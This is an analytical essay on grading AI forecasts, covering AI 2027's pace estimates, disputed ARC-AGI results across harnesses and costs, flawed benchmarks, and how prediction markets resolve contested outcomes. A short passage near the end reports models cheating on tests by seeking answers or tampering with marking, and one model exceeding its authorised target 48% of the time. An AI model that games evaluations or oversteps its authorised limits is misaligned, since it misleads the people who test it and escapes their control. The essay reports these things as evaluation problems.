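|---|---|---|
| Categories, lowest figure | 0.58 | April 2028 |
| Categories, highest figure | 0.66 | November 2027 |
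| Individual predictions, mean | 0.75 | August 2027 |
| Individual predictions, median | 0.84 | May 2027 |

The same 15 comparisons therefore support starting dates almost a year apart. The authors calculated that, at 65%, the process would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing and research staff, they moved it to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

### Grading against a line that moved

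METR's time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. AI Futures Project compared the horizon for 80% success with two forecast curves, after adjusting for a change in METR's set of tasks. One curve was a central trajectory from the group's April 2025 model, and it had AI matching the best human programmers in March 2027. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of that trajectory, but only 0.66 times the pace of the one the group had originally shown on a graph, which contained an error.

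Both numbers are useful: the first measures the accuracy of the model as its authors had intended to present it, and the second measures the accuracy of what readers saw. A ledger should use the second as the grade for the published forecast. Otherwise forecasters could correct errors after the fact whenever the correction brought them closer to the outcome. The ledger can list 1.04 separately, labelled as the result for the corrected curve. If the headline score is an average of five equally weighted categories, switching between the two numbers would change it by nearly 8 percentage points.

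The forecast of research speed-up is harder to score. AI 2027 put the speed-up from AI in the software side of AI research at 1.5 times in early 2026 and 1.9 times by the end of that year. In mid-2025, after the scenario came out, METR published a trial in which experienced developers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools. AI Futures Project then lowered its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. Its new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its old estimate for the beginning of that year.

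Correcting the starting estimate can change the multiplier. In an invented example, a forecaster thinks the speed-up is 1.30 and expects it to reach 1.60. Later evidence suggests that it was 1.05 at the start and has reached 1.35. The speed-up rose by 0.30 from the corrected start, as forecast, so the multiplier is 1, whereas measuring from the original estimate gives a rise of only 0.05 and a multiplier of 0.17.

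The actual grade was also 17%, and Second Thoughts initially took it to mean that the speed-up was only 17% of what had been predicted. Since the blog's author considered this the most important part of the forecast, it seemed to undermine the headline of 65%. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, replied that the slope of the line was similar to what they had expected, but the whole line had shifted down. Lifland agreed, but wrote that progress was "17% slower" than predicted. Taken literally, that would be a multiplier of 0.83, but he was explaining why the number was so low, so he probably meant 17% of the predicted pace. A ledger could avoid this confusion by printing the starting value, the forecast value and the latest estimate beside every multiplier.

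It is fair to call this grade harsh. If a line is lower than expected but has the right slope, later milestones arrive late by a fixed amount, whereas a multiplier of 0.17 implies that everything will take six times as long. Yet leaving the error out of the score would be too lenient, because the forecasters were wrong about how much AI was already helping researchers, and that mistake also delays the milestones. The best record would grade the starting estimate and the growth since then separately.

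Neither grade can be precise, because nobody observes the speed-up directly, and a multiplier given to two digits hides how much the estimates disagree. At the low end of the evidence on coding alone, as of August 2026, a METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. At the high end, a survey of Anthropic's employees gave an average of 4 times. Kokotajlo's own median was 2.

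### A scenario is not a median forecast

A pace below 1 shows that the world moved more slowly than the scenario, but not necessarily more slowly than its authors expected. Lifland told AXRP that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but that his median had moved later by publication. The team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years. They also chose not to make every step the most likely one, because that would have left the story with too few surprises.

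Lifland's own median for an AI as good as the best human programmers was 2030, about three years after the scenario's date. If events ran slower than the scenario by a constant factor, reaching that milestone in 2030 would mean a pace of 0.4 or less. The measured pace of 0.65 counts against the scenario, but by this calculation it was faster than Lifland's median forecast implied. A fair record of his accuracy would score his probability distribution over dates, using the CRPS in months, and grade the scenario separately.

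The constant factor is doubtful. A reader of Second Thoughts objected that AI 2027 combines two stories, ordinary progress until early 2027 and a huge leap afterwards, and that the first doesn't imply the second. The objection is right about the grading, because benchmark scores and revenue from 2025 are weak evidence of how quickly an AI that automates research would improve its successors. Lifland expects useful evidence before AI reaches that point, but his group warned that by the end of 2026 it would probably still be hard to be confident either way about a takeoff in 2027.

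### When authors grade their own prose

AI Futures Project concluded that most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on pace. It didn't count them, and it judged individual passages with phrases such as "seems correct" and "broadly accurate". Some passages were also very easy to get right. AI Futures Project admits that a long description of how companies train a model to follow written rules was already true at publication.

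The authors graded some of their forecasts strictly. Their scenario put the leading company's rivals three to nine months behind, but they judged the real lead to be no more than two months. They also cited xAI's chatbot calling itself "MechaHitler" as a counterexample to their forecast that extreme incidents like those of 2023–2024 would stop. But when a passage was partly right, they tended to grade its general idea rather than its details. In the scenario, people give coding agents instructions through the workplace chat programs Slack and Teams. The authors did not see especially heavy use of this kind, but they approved the passage because people were using agents more autonomously.

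Commenters on the AI Futures Project post found weaknesses that its authors had missed. One noted that the group's graph showed Agent-1, the scenario's model of late 2025, with an 80% time horizon of between a week and a month of work. No real model was close to that, so the commenter asked how the passages about Agent-1 could be mostly correct. Another disputed the verdict that bioweapon capabilities were "on track", which rested on higher risk ratings from OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for its stricter safeguards, and the underlying studies mostly tested help for novices. A third pointed out that the public now got the best models soon after the companies had them, whereas the scenario seemed to describe months of secret use. One author agreed and said he had forgotten to mention it.

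The scenario still seems to have described 2025 fairly well, but these objections show that "most predictions are on pace" is a much weaker result than the numerical one. Outside graders could improve on it if, before looking at what happened, they split the text into claims and marked which were already true in April 2025.

### The revisions of August and November 2026

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, depending on the choice of measures and averages, and used 75% as its working figure. At that pace, AI would be able to replace the leading company's software engineers by mid-2027, or by early 2028 at 60%.

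Not all of the rise from 65% reflects faster progress, because the list of predictions also changed. The new list omits the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025, including the poor result on SWE-bench Verified, and the computing forecasts for late 2025, which had mostly done well. It also splits the research speed-up into separate figures for public and internal models, and leaves out a forecast about the largest Chinese company's computing budget for lack of data. These changes were disclosed, and dropping old dates is reasonable when estimating the current pace, but they make the two headline figures hard to compare. Grading the original list again with new data would have shown how much of the rise came from faster progress and how much from the changes to the list.

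Their largest error was now a forecast of how prominent AI would be to the public, which they had tied to a survey that showed no change. The authors wondered whether they had picked a bad measure, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year before. In the discussion of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a reader replied that the forecast was wrong in spirit too, and that the authors mostly noticed people already interested in AI. One of the authors conceded that readers who knew nothing else should trust the survey over his impressions.

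He also suggested that they should perhaps have excluded public awareness, because AI doesn't improve faster when more people know about it. The argument is sound, and the reader accepted it. But it applied equally well before the forecast failed, and dropping the category now would raise the measured pace. It is cleaner to keep the category in the scenario's overall grade and announce that future estimates of AI progress will exclude it.

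The qualitative predictions had also become less accurate. The authors thought the early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", was very accurate. They called the next chapter, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss because China did not appear to have merged its AI projects under state direction.

Three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if these figures were right, the acceleration caused by AI was five months ahead of AI 2027. The scenario's grade of 17% in February was for AI's effect on AI research, which now seemed to be ahead of schedule.

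This lead depends heavily on METR's central estimate. METR would not have been surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At the low end, with the same 80% share, AI would be speeding up progress by only about 1.2 times. METR also said it had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, though it doubted that any would change its main conclusions.

Other evidence from that November suggested slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam used OpenAI's data on its internal research tasks to show that the length of task its AI could complete with 80% success had grown far more slowly from June to October than AI 2027 projected. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark, while real work is messier. Naam used little or no Anthropic data, because Anthropic had not released comparable detail, so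 his result doesn't directly contradict METR's. One company could be speeding up its research while another's systems still struggled with long assignments. The pace relative to AI 2027 therefore has no single value, and a ledger should name the quantity and the company in each comparison.

The November update reports that, after METR's estimate, all its authors thought an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance somewhat below 50%. They disagree about a dated event, but the update defines that event by whether a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI, which outsiders may find hard to check even after 2027.

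## The ARC-AGI results and other outcomes with several readings

Even a carefully worded entry can be disputed, because a test can produce several results that all seem to fit it. A result is contested when informed people applying the same wording resolve the entry differently. This has happened three times with the ARC-AGI puzzle tests. Each time, people mostly accepted the scores but disagreed about which one counted.

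### What ARC-AGI tests

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first version, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules involve only simple ideas such as objects and symmetry, and each puzzle has a different rule, so memorised answers should be of little use. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but needs longer chains of reasoning. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), people take on average about 30 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

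ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of small video games without instructions. The player sees a grid, has a few possible moves, and must discover how the game works and what counts as winning.

ARC Prize, the non-profit foundation that runs the tests, keeps some of the puzzles secret. Developers can train their systems on ARC-AGI-1's public training set and test them on its public evaluation set of 400 puzzles. ARC Prize tests companies' models on another 100 puzzles, which it calls "semi-private" because they pass through the companies' servers and could leak. It reserves a fully private set for a contest on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 55 in each of the two hidden sets.

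A high score on the public games is weak evidence of capability. ARC Prize has released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying recorded human moves. The software company Agno raised a small Gemini model's score from 37% to 96% by giving it notes that a stronger model had written while playing.

### One forecast with four answers

On 20 December 2024 ARC Prize and OpenAI announced results for an early version of o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) lists four runs:

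| Puzzles | Samples per puzzle | Score | Listed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private set | 6 | 75.7% | $2,680 |
| Semi-private set | 1,024 | 87.5% | $456,000 |
| Public evaluation set | 6 | 82.8% | $66,772 |
| Public evaluation set | 1,024 | 91.5% | $760,000 |

The larger runs scored 87.5% and used about 172 times as much compute as the smaller runs, which scored 75.7%. Only the smaller runs met the $10,000 spending limit for ARC Prize's public leaderboard. OpenAI had also trained the model on three quarters of the public training set. That set exists for training, but ARC Prize had not tested a version of the model without this training and couldn't tell how much it had helped.

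Suppose a ledger had contained the entry "at least 85% on ARC-AGI-1 by the end of 2024". A grader could defend any of these readings:

| Reading | Score that counts | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden puzzles, at any cost | 87.5% | Yes |
| Hidden puzzles, within $10,000 | 75.7% | No |
| Public evaluation puzzles, within about $10,000 | 82.8% | No |
| Hidden puzzles, by a model not trained on ARC-AGI puzzles | None available | Unresolved |

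If the ledger entry has only those words, the first reading is the most natural, because they don't mention cost or training. But 85% was also the threshold for ARC Prize's Grand Prize, which required an efficient, open-source system. A forecaster who took the number from the prize could reasonably claim that its conditions also applied. The best entry in the 2024 contest reached only 53.5%. The fourth reading suits someone who wants to know how well a model handles unfamiliar tasks, which is what Chollet designed the test to measure.

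An entry that required a publicly available model would also have failed. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and confirmed that the released model was not the version ARC Prize had tested. It scored 53% on the semi-private set at its medium setting.

A real market had more of the conditions written down. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's Manifold question, *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set*, applied a cost restriction "roughly in line" with the $10,000 limit. It resolved to no for 1 January 2025, and the later dates stayed open. One trader had argued for this outcome, saying that o3 passed 85% but cost far too much. The rules also excluded systems that seemed heavily overfit, meaning they did much worse on the hidden puzzles than on the public ones. The early o3 scored 4 points lower on the hidden puzzles in the large run and 7 points lower in the small one. If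 the cost clause had not settled the matter, someone would have had to decide whether those gaps counted as heavy overfitting.

The cost clause was also less clear than it looked. Greenblatt acknowledged in his rules that it was unclear how to treat a private model with no known price, and the early o3 was such a model. ARC Prize has since repriced the runs twice, using the prices of other OpenAI models. Three of the listed costs work out at $80 per million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The fourth, for the small run on public puzzles, works out at about $600 per million, apparently left over from the earlier repricing. At that price, the run that scored 75.7% would have cost about $20,000, twice the limit. The repricing makes no difference at a threshold of 85%, because neither of the cheaper runs reached it. With a threshold of 75% on the hidden puzzles, a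 grader who followed ARC Prize's prices would have switched from yes to no in March 2025 and back to yes that December.

In November 2025 a preview of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think also scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) gives a presumed cost of about $44 per puzzle, or $4,400 for 100 puzzles. If that is right, a system reached 85% within the spending limit about eleven months after one had reached it without the limit.

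### Three records on ARC-AGI-2

At the end of 2025 the second version of the test had three different record holders. ARC Prize (2025) reported these figures on 5 December:

| Kind of system | Best score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Contest entry, by Nvidia's team NVARC | 24% | $0.20 |
| Commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Refinement system, by the company Poetiq | 54% | About $30 |

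A refinement system is software that makes a model produce many candidate answers, checks them against the examples and prompts the model to improve them. Poetiq built its system on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 31% by itself, and the software added 23 points without changing the model. Contest entrants couldn't afford such methods. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists their limit as $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, which would have cost about $3,600 with Poetiq's system.

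Traders on Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?* noticed this difference. One bet on no, then wondered whether the title and the description matched, since commercial models might score much higher than anything that could win the prize. Another worked out that only open-source systems within the $50 limit counted. The market resolved to no on the day ARC Prize reported Poetiq's verified score of 54%. That was correct, because the words "prize winning" excluded that score. A similar market, titled *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score >=50% in 2025?*, once traded at 6%. On a plain reading of that title, the 54% score met its condition.

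*What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* (2025), a question on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open, is a similar case. The 23 forecasters gave a combined 73% to six well-known AI companies, including 29% to OpenAI, and 28% to "another organization", which was the correct answer (percentages are rounded). The question asked about the contest, but its rules directed readers to a leaderboard that also lists commercial models. Some forecasters may have been predicting the leaderboard ranking instead of the contest result, and others may not have known how strict the contest's limits were.

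Comparisons with people were ambiguous as well. Typical members of the public averaged 60% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize also used a human score of 100%, because at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. Chollet had predicted in 2024 that a smart person would score over 95%. A forecast of "human level by the end of 2025" was a miss by all three measures, since even Poetiq's system scored below 60%. An AI score of 80% would have made the forecast a hit by the first measure and a miss by the other two.

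ARC Prize also had doubts about what the rising scores meant. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. ARC-AGI uses those codes, but ARC Prize's instructions had mentioned neither the test nor the codes. The foundation concluded that the model had probably seen a lot of ARC-AGI data in training. It believed that such exposure was raising scores, perhaps unintentionally, but couldn't say by how much. A grader can ignore this if the entry asks only for a verified score, but it matters to anyone who uses the score as evidence that AI adapts to new problems.

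### 62.7% or 99.9%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, no leading model scored above 1%. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the new model on the semi-private games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

Neither score is the share of games that Astra finished. For each level, ARC Prize takes the median number of moves among the people who completed it. If that human baseline is h and the model needs a moves, then:

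level score = (h / a)², with h / a capped at 1.15

A model that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels have more weight, and in a five-level game the last counts five times as much as the first. A model that plays the first three levels as efficiently as a person and then gets stuck scores 40% for the game. One that finishes all five but needs one and a half times as many moves scores 44%. The scores are close even though only the second model finishes the game, and a forecast that an AI will "solve" some percentage of ARC-AGI-3 could refer to either performance.

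Astra's two scores differ because the tests used different harnesses. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same plain interface, and the model keeps only the notes it writes between moves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the developer built for its own model. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work.

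Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. At its maximum reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. With reasoning set to "none", it scored 35.2% and 96.7%, respectively. The 99.9% was the best of six Provider Adapter runs, all of which scored at least 96.7%.

OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also cut off the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, the score of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI gains from a higher score, but it uses the same settings in its own products,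 and ARC Prize's later tests of Astra on hidden games confirmed that the settings make a large difference.

ARC Prize had good reasons for its original policy of keeping special harnesses out of the official results. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one public game and left it at 0% on another. The harness's designers had in effect put their own knowledge of certain games into the software. That is a weak objection to the Provider Adapter, which manages the model's memory and scored almost 100% on games OpenAI had not seen. ARC Prize still prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies, and it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that harness.

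The scores reported during 2026 varied with both the set of games and the harness:

| System | Games | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, best at release | Semi-private | Official, no special harness | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | Standard harness | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Standard harness | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's settings | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning | Semi-private | Standard harness | 62.7% |
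| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning | Semi-private | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. Sol's 38.3% can't be fairly compared with the 99.9% either, because it comes from the easier public games.

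Suppose someone had forecast in April 2026 that a model would reach 90% on the official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard by the end of September. The leaderboard then had only one kind of result, and ARC Prize had announced that special harnesses would not count. In September the foundation began to report both harnesses. The forecast was a miss under the April rules, with a score of 62.7%, but a hit under the September rules, with 99.9%. The April rules are the better basis for scoring it, because they were the ones the forecaster could have read. A forecast only that "an AI system" would reach 90% on the hidden games should count as a hit.

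A very strict trader could argue that neither score counts. According to a note on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, it shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, but the cheapest of Astra's twelve runs cost $17,332. ARC Prize evidently doesn't apply the old limit to these results, but an entry that relied on the note would need a ruling.

The comparison with humans again depends on which humans are counted. ARC Prize's statement that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. That could be true even if the average tester finished only one game in five. OpenAI estimated from the public game records that the average tester would score 48%. If that is roughly right, Astra beat the average tester even with the Standard harness, since the hidden games are harder for people too. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed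 fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. That baseline is demanding because it leaves out everyone who failed to complete the level.

*AI 大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported a weekly ranking based on users' votes in which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had newer models by the end of November 2026. Such models can score noticeably higher than Astra on ARC-AGI-3 only under the Standard harness.

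### Where other disputes come from

The ARC-AGI disputes arose mainly because several valid measurements existed. People can also contest a result because the measurement was flawed or because no independent party made it.

Some tests mark correct answers as wrong. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed in the software-repair test SWE-bench Verified. It found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. Those tasks make up about 16% of the 500 in the set. If their checks rejected every correct solution, a flawless programmer would score about 84%, which is below the scores that AI 2027 and *AI and Its Consequences* had forecast. The true ceiling is probably higher, because a faulty check may accept some correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training,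 which pushes scores up. A grader can still resolve an entry about a published score, but a miss by a few points is poor evidence that the models lacked the skill.

When a test's owners correct such errors, older forecasts may refer to something that nobody measures any more. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a second version of its FrontierMath problems after finding errors in 42% of them. The hardest tier had 50 problems at launch and 43 in the new version. OpenAI later claimed that Astra scored 98% on this tier. That score might make a forecast of "90% of the hardest tier" a hit, but a forecast of "45 problems from the hardest tier" could no longer come true.

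Small corrections can change a ranking. The March 2026 version of *ARC-AGI-3* listed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the best model at release, with 0.37%. The April version, which reported rescored results, put Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50% and Gemini second with 0.40%. Whether a forecast naming either model as the leader at release counts as a hit therefore depends on which version the grader uses.

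A model may also cheat during a test, for example by looking for the answers or tampering with the marking program. Suppose it completes 40 of 100 tasks honestly, fails 40 and cheats on 20. Its success rate is 60% if cheating counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure, and 50% if the tester excludes those tasks. Because of cheating, METR published three values for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June 2026, and did not consider its figures robust. A ledger entry on "METR's time horizon" therefore needs a rule for choosing among several values. OpenAI found a related problem when it tested what models do when a task is difficult or impossible. Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, while Astra never did.

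Self-reported scores leave doubt about the marking. A forecast that required official grading at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, for example, could count Google DeepMind's result but not OpenAI's. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence (2026) forecast with 80% confidence that AI would solve the hardest problem at that year's contest. In August it counted this as decisively achieved, because several systems had scored a perfect 42 out of 42. A perfect score includes the hardest problem, whichever one that was. But the post does not mention who marked the answers, and anyone scoring the forecast under a strict verification rule would have to find out.

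Companies can also revise their own figures after someone has used them. TNW reports Fortune's finding that OpenAI changed five numbers in its launch post for Astra. The model's hallucination rate, a measure of how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The post's FrontierMath score for Claude Fable 5.1, a competing model from Anthropic, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. A ledger entry with a threshold of 80% for that score would have changed from a hit to a miss and back to a hit.

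Independent testing reduces these problems, though the testers may have ties to the companies. ARC Prize certifies scores on hidden puzzles and has an academic panel to audit its process, but five AI companies sponsor its work on ARC-AGI-3.

Specialised harnesses cause fewer disputes when the forecast's rules cover them in advance. Planned Obsolescence gave a 20% chance that by the end of 2026 an AI would win at the card-based strategy game Slay the Spire 2 about as often as a top player with 50 hours of practice. Its rules required a generic harness and no special training for the game. In one project, agents using software designed for the game won 6 of 10 runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a higher one. According to OpenAI's July post, Sol won a daily challenge in the game using Codex, a general coding tool. The project's agents had the wrong kind of harness and didn't play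 well enough, and Sol's win was only one game. Planned Obsolescence therefore left the forecast open, which is hard to dispute under its rules.

A forecast that an AI would "clear every level of ARC-AGI-3" doesn't specify whether the AI may use a harness. According to TNW, Claude Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia, but had scored 30.2% without it.

### Disputes about what a score means

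Sometimes everyone accepts the measurement but disagrees about what it shows. Planned Obsolescence had also given a 20% chance that AI would write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference. By August, AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and formal proof checkers had verified them. Its author announced that the milestone had been reached. Several readers replied that AI couldn't explain its research well enough to write the paper by itself. She agreed that this made the result ambiguous, but felt that AI had met the forecast "in spirit", because she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics. The readers were right about the wording, since the forecast specified a paper. Her view is still useful information about AI's mathematical ability, and it belongs in a comment beside the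 grade.

The largest dispute of this kind is whether ARC-AGI scores show that AI has reached general intelligence. According to TNW, OpenAI declared the AGI era based on Astra's 99.9% score. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". This standard predates the result. In 2024 Chollet wrote that passing ARC-AGI would not amount to AGI, and that o3 still failed some very easy tasks.

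Astra had to discover the rules and goals of unfamiliar games, and it did so with fewer moves than most people who finished them, which is a reason to take the score seriously. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, called the result "a meaningful step change" in a statement that OpenAI published. But the games have fixed rules, a small set of moves and a definite way to win, which is true of few jobs. TNW also reports that Astra scored the same as the model it replaced on a broad index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Astra's results are strong evidence that it can learn small, closed systems quickly, but much weaker evidence about how well it would do the other things people do.

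By ARC Prize's own standard, no score on one version of ARC-AGI could settle whether AI has reached AGI. Chollet's test for AGI is that people can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. To resolve a forecast on that basis, someone would have to search for such tasks and fail, so the ledger entry would need to specify who searches and when they may stop. ARC Prize also plans to replace each version as AI catches up with it, so people may never agree on how to resolve a forecast that AI will "beat ARC-AGI" if it doesn't include a version number.

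People who disagree about general intelligence can still make forecasts that test their reasons. Before ARC-AGI-3 came out, ARC Prize expected AI to remain less efficient than humans, and thought it might need many more moves than a person even when it solved a game. Astra's results contradicted this, and ARC Prize reported the mistake itself. It now thinks that once a leading model understands a game, the model generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

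## How to score a contested result

When informed people disagree about an outcome, the keeper of a ledger still has to decide what goes in the score column. The keeper can follow the letter of the criteria, follow their evident purpose, annul the entry, record a fractional outcome such as 60% "yes", or publish the score under every reading. Suppose a forecaster gave a claim a 90% chance, and its wording points to "no" but its purpose points to "yes". The choice of treatment then matters more than anything the forecaster did:

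| Treatment | Brier score of the 90% forecast | How someone can abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | 0.81 | Search the criteria for a technicality that turns a loss into a win |
| Purpose | 0.01 | Decide after the event what the entry was meant to ask |
| Annulment | None | Annul the losses and keep the wins |
| Fractional outcome, 60% "yes" | 0.33 | Give credit for near misses, or pick 50% to avoid an argument |
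| Every reading | 0.01 and 0.81 | Invent far-fetched readings to blur a bad result, or quote only the better score |

### What forecasting sites do

Metaculus follows the written text of a question most closely. It compares resolution criteria to a legal contract and departs from them only when it must, because two careful readers who understand a question differently can't both get a fair score. If the facts are unclear, for example because news reports conflict, the question resolves as "Ambiguous". If the facts are clear but the question doesn't cover them, Metaculus annuls it. Ambiguous and annulled questions aren't scored. Anyone who first complains about unclear wording after a question has closed needs stronger evidence, which discourages forecasters from keeping quiet about a flaw until they have lost.

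On Manifold, the person who wrote a question also resolves it. The writer can resolve it to a percentage if there is a good justification, but only moderators or staff can cancel it. When the criteria are unclear and the writer has disappeared, the guidance for moderators is to cancel the question unless three out of three agree on how to read the criteria. Moderators correct a resolution that everyone considers wrong but leave a defensible one alone, even if the defence is poor. Under Manifold's *Guidance for running a market*, writers should also clarify vague criteria and not exploit technicalities in their own questions.

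Polymarket, where people bet real money, uses a challenge system run by a separate organisation, UMA. According to Polymarket, anyone can propose an outcome by depositing money, typically $750, and others have two hours to challenge it by depositing the same amount. After a second challenge, holders of UMA's digital token vote. Their options are yes, no, "unknown/50-50" or "too early", according to Polymarket Guide's *What is UMA?*. Polymarket may clarify the rules during trading but may not change a question's fundamental intent. UMA's *What are prediction market clarifications?* reports that UMA's voters have never gone against a clarification, so in practice a clarification seems to decide the result.

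These voters give more weight to a question's purpose than Metaculus does. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, an archive of past decisions, advises reading the criteria first, but also asking how a reasonable participant would have understood the question at the start. A question about eating a sandwich, for example, would exclude hot dogs. According to the archive, the results can be inconsistent. The rules for a motor race and for New York's mayoral primary both allowed a consensus of credible reporting to settle the outcome. Voters insisted on official confirmation for the race, but the primary resolved on news reports without a dispute. Some voters have also held bets in the markets they ruled on, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis described by Chepkova (2026) in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*.

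Better wording alone may not prevent many of these disputes. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, found 558 disputed events among about 140,000 on Polymarket. They gave four language models the rules of disputed and undisputed events in equal numbers and asked which ones users would dispute. The best model was right 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They conclude that disputes come mainly from what happens after the rules are written, such as conflicting reports. The models may have been bad at spotting weak wording, but one of the paper's examples supports the conclusion. People bet over $200 million on whether Ukraine's President Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July 2025. "Suit" probably seemed clear until he attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. People disagreed about whether that was a suit, and the voters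 decided on "no".

### When the letter and the purpose conflict

The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad produced a conflict of this kind. The Polymarket question in *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, which drew about $1 million in bets, was whether "any AI gets a gold medal", but its listed source was the websites of two AI prizes. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* reproduces a statement from that July in which the Olympiad's president confirmed that Google DeepMind had earned "a gold medal score". But the statement did not come from either prize, and "yes" was almost worthless in the last listed trades, so traders evidently expected the outcome to depend on the prize sites.

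The best argument for following the purpose is that people read forecasts to learn about the world. Most readers of this question wanted to know whether AI could do mathematics at gold-medal level, and by the end of July they knew it could. If a ledger recorded "no", a forecaster who had said 70% would score 0.49 instead of 0.09 and would look worse than someone who had underestimated AI. Conflicts between wording and purpose are not rare, even in carefully worded questions. A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* wrote that Metaculus questions quite often resolve against a fairly clear common-sense answer because of what most people would call a technicality.

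On the other hand, the written criteria are the only thing that every forecaster saw, and some people take technicalities into account when they forecast. Before the contest, a commenter on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* noticed that real-money markets stood at about 30%, against 70% on Manifold. Another suggested that the real-money questions required an open-source AI. If that explains the gap, those traders had accounted for the rules, and grading by the question's purpose would penalize them for it.

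The purpose of a question can also be harder to identify than it seems. After the contest, the mathematician Terence Tao listed ways to make the exam easier while the students still write their own answers. They could have several days per problem, or the team leader could submit only the best of six attempts. A team that might miss bronze under normal conditions could then reliably win gold. "An AI got gold" could refer to any of these formats, and only written conditions can settle which one counts. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) covered models that at least some members of the public could use by the time of the contest. It resolved to no that July. This is a sensible question, but its purpose differs from that of a question about what the leading laboratories can do.

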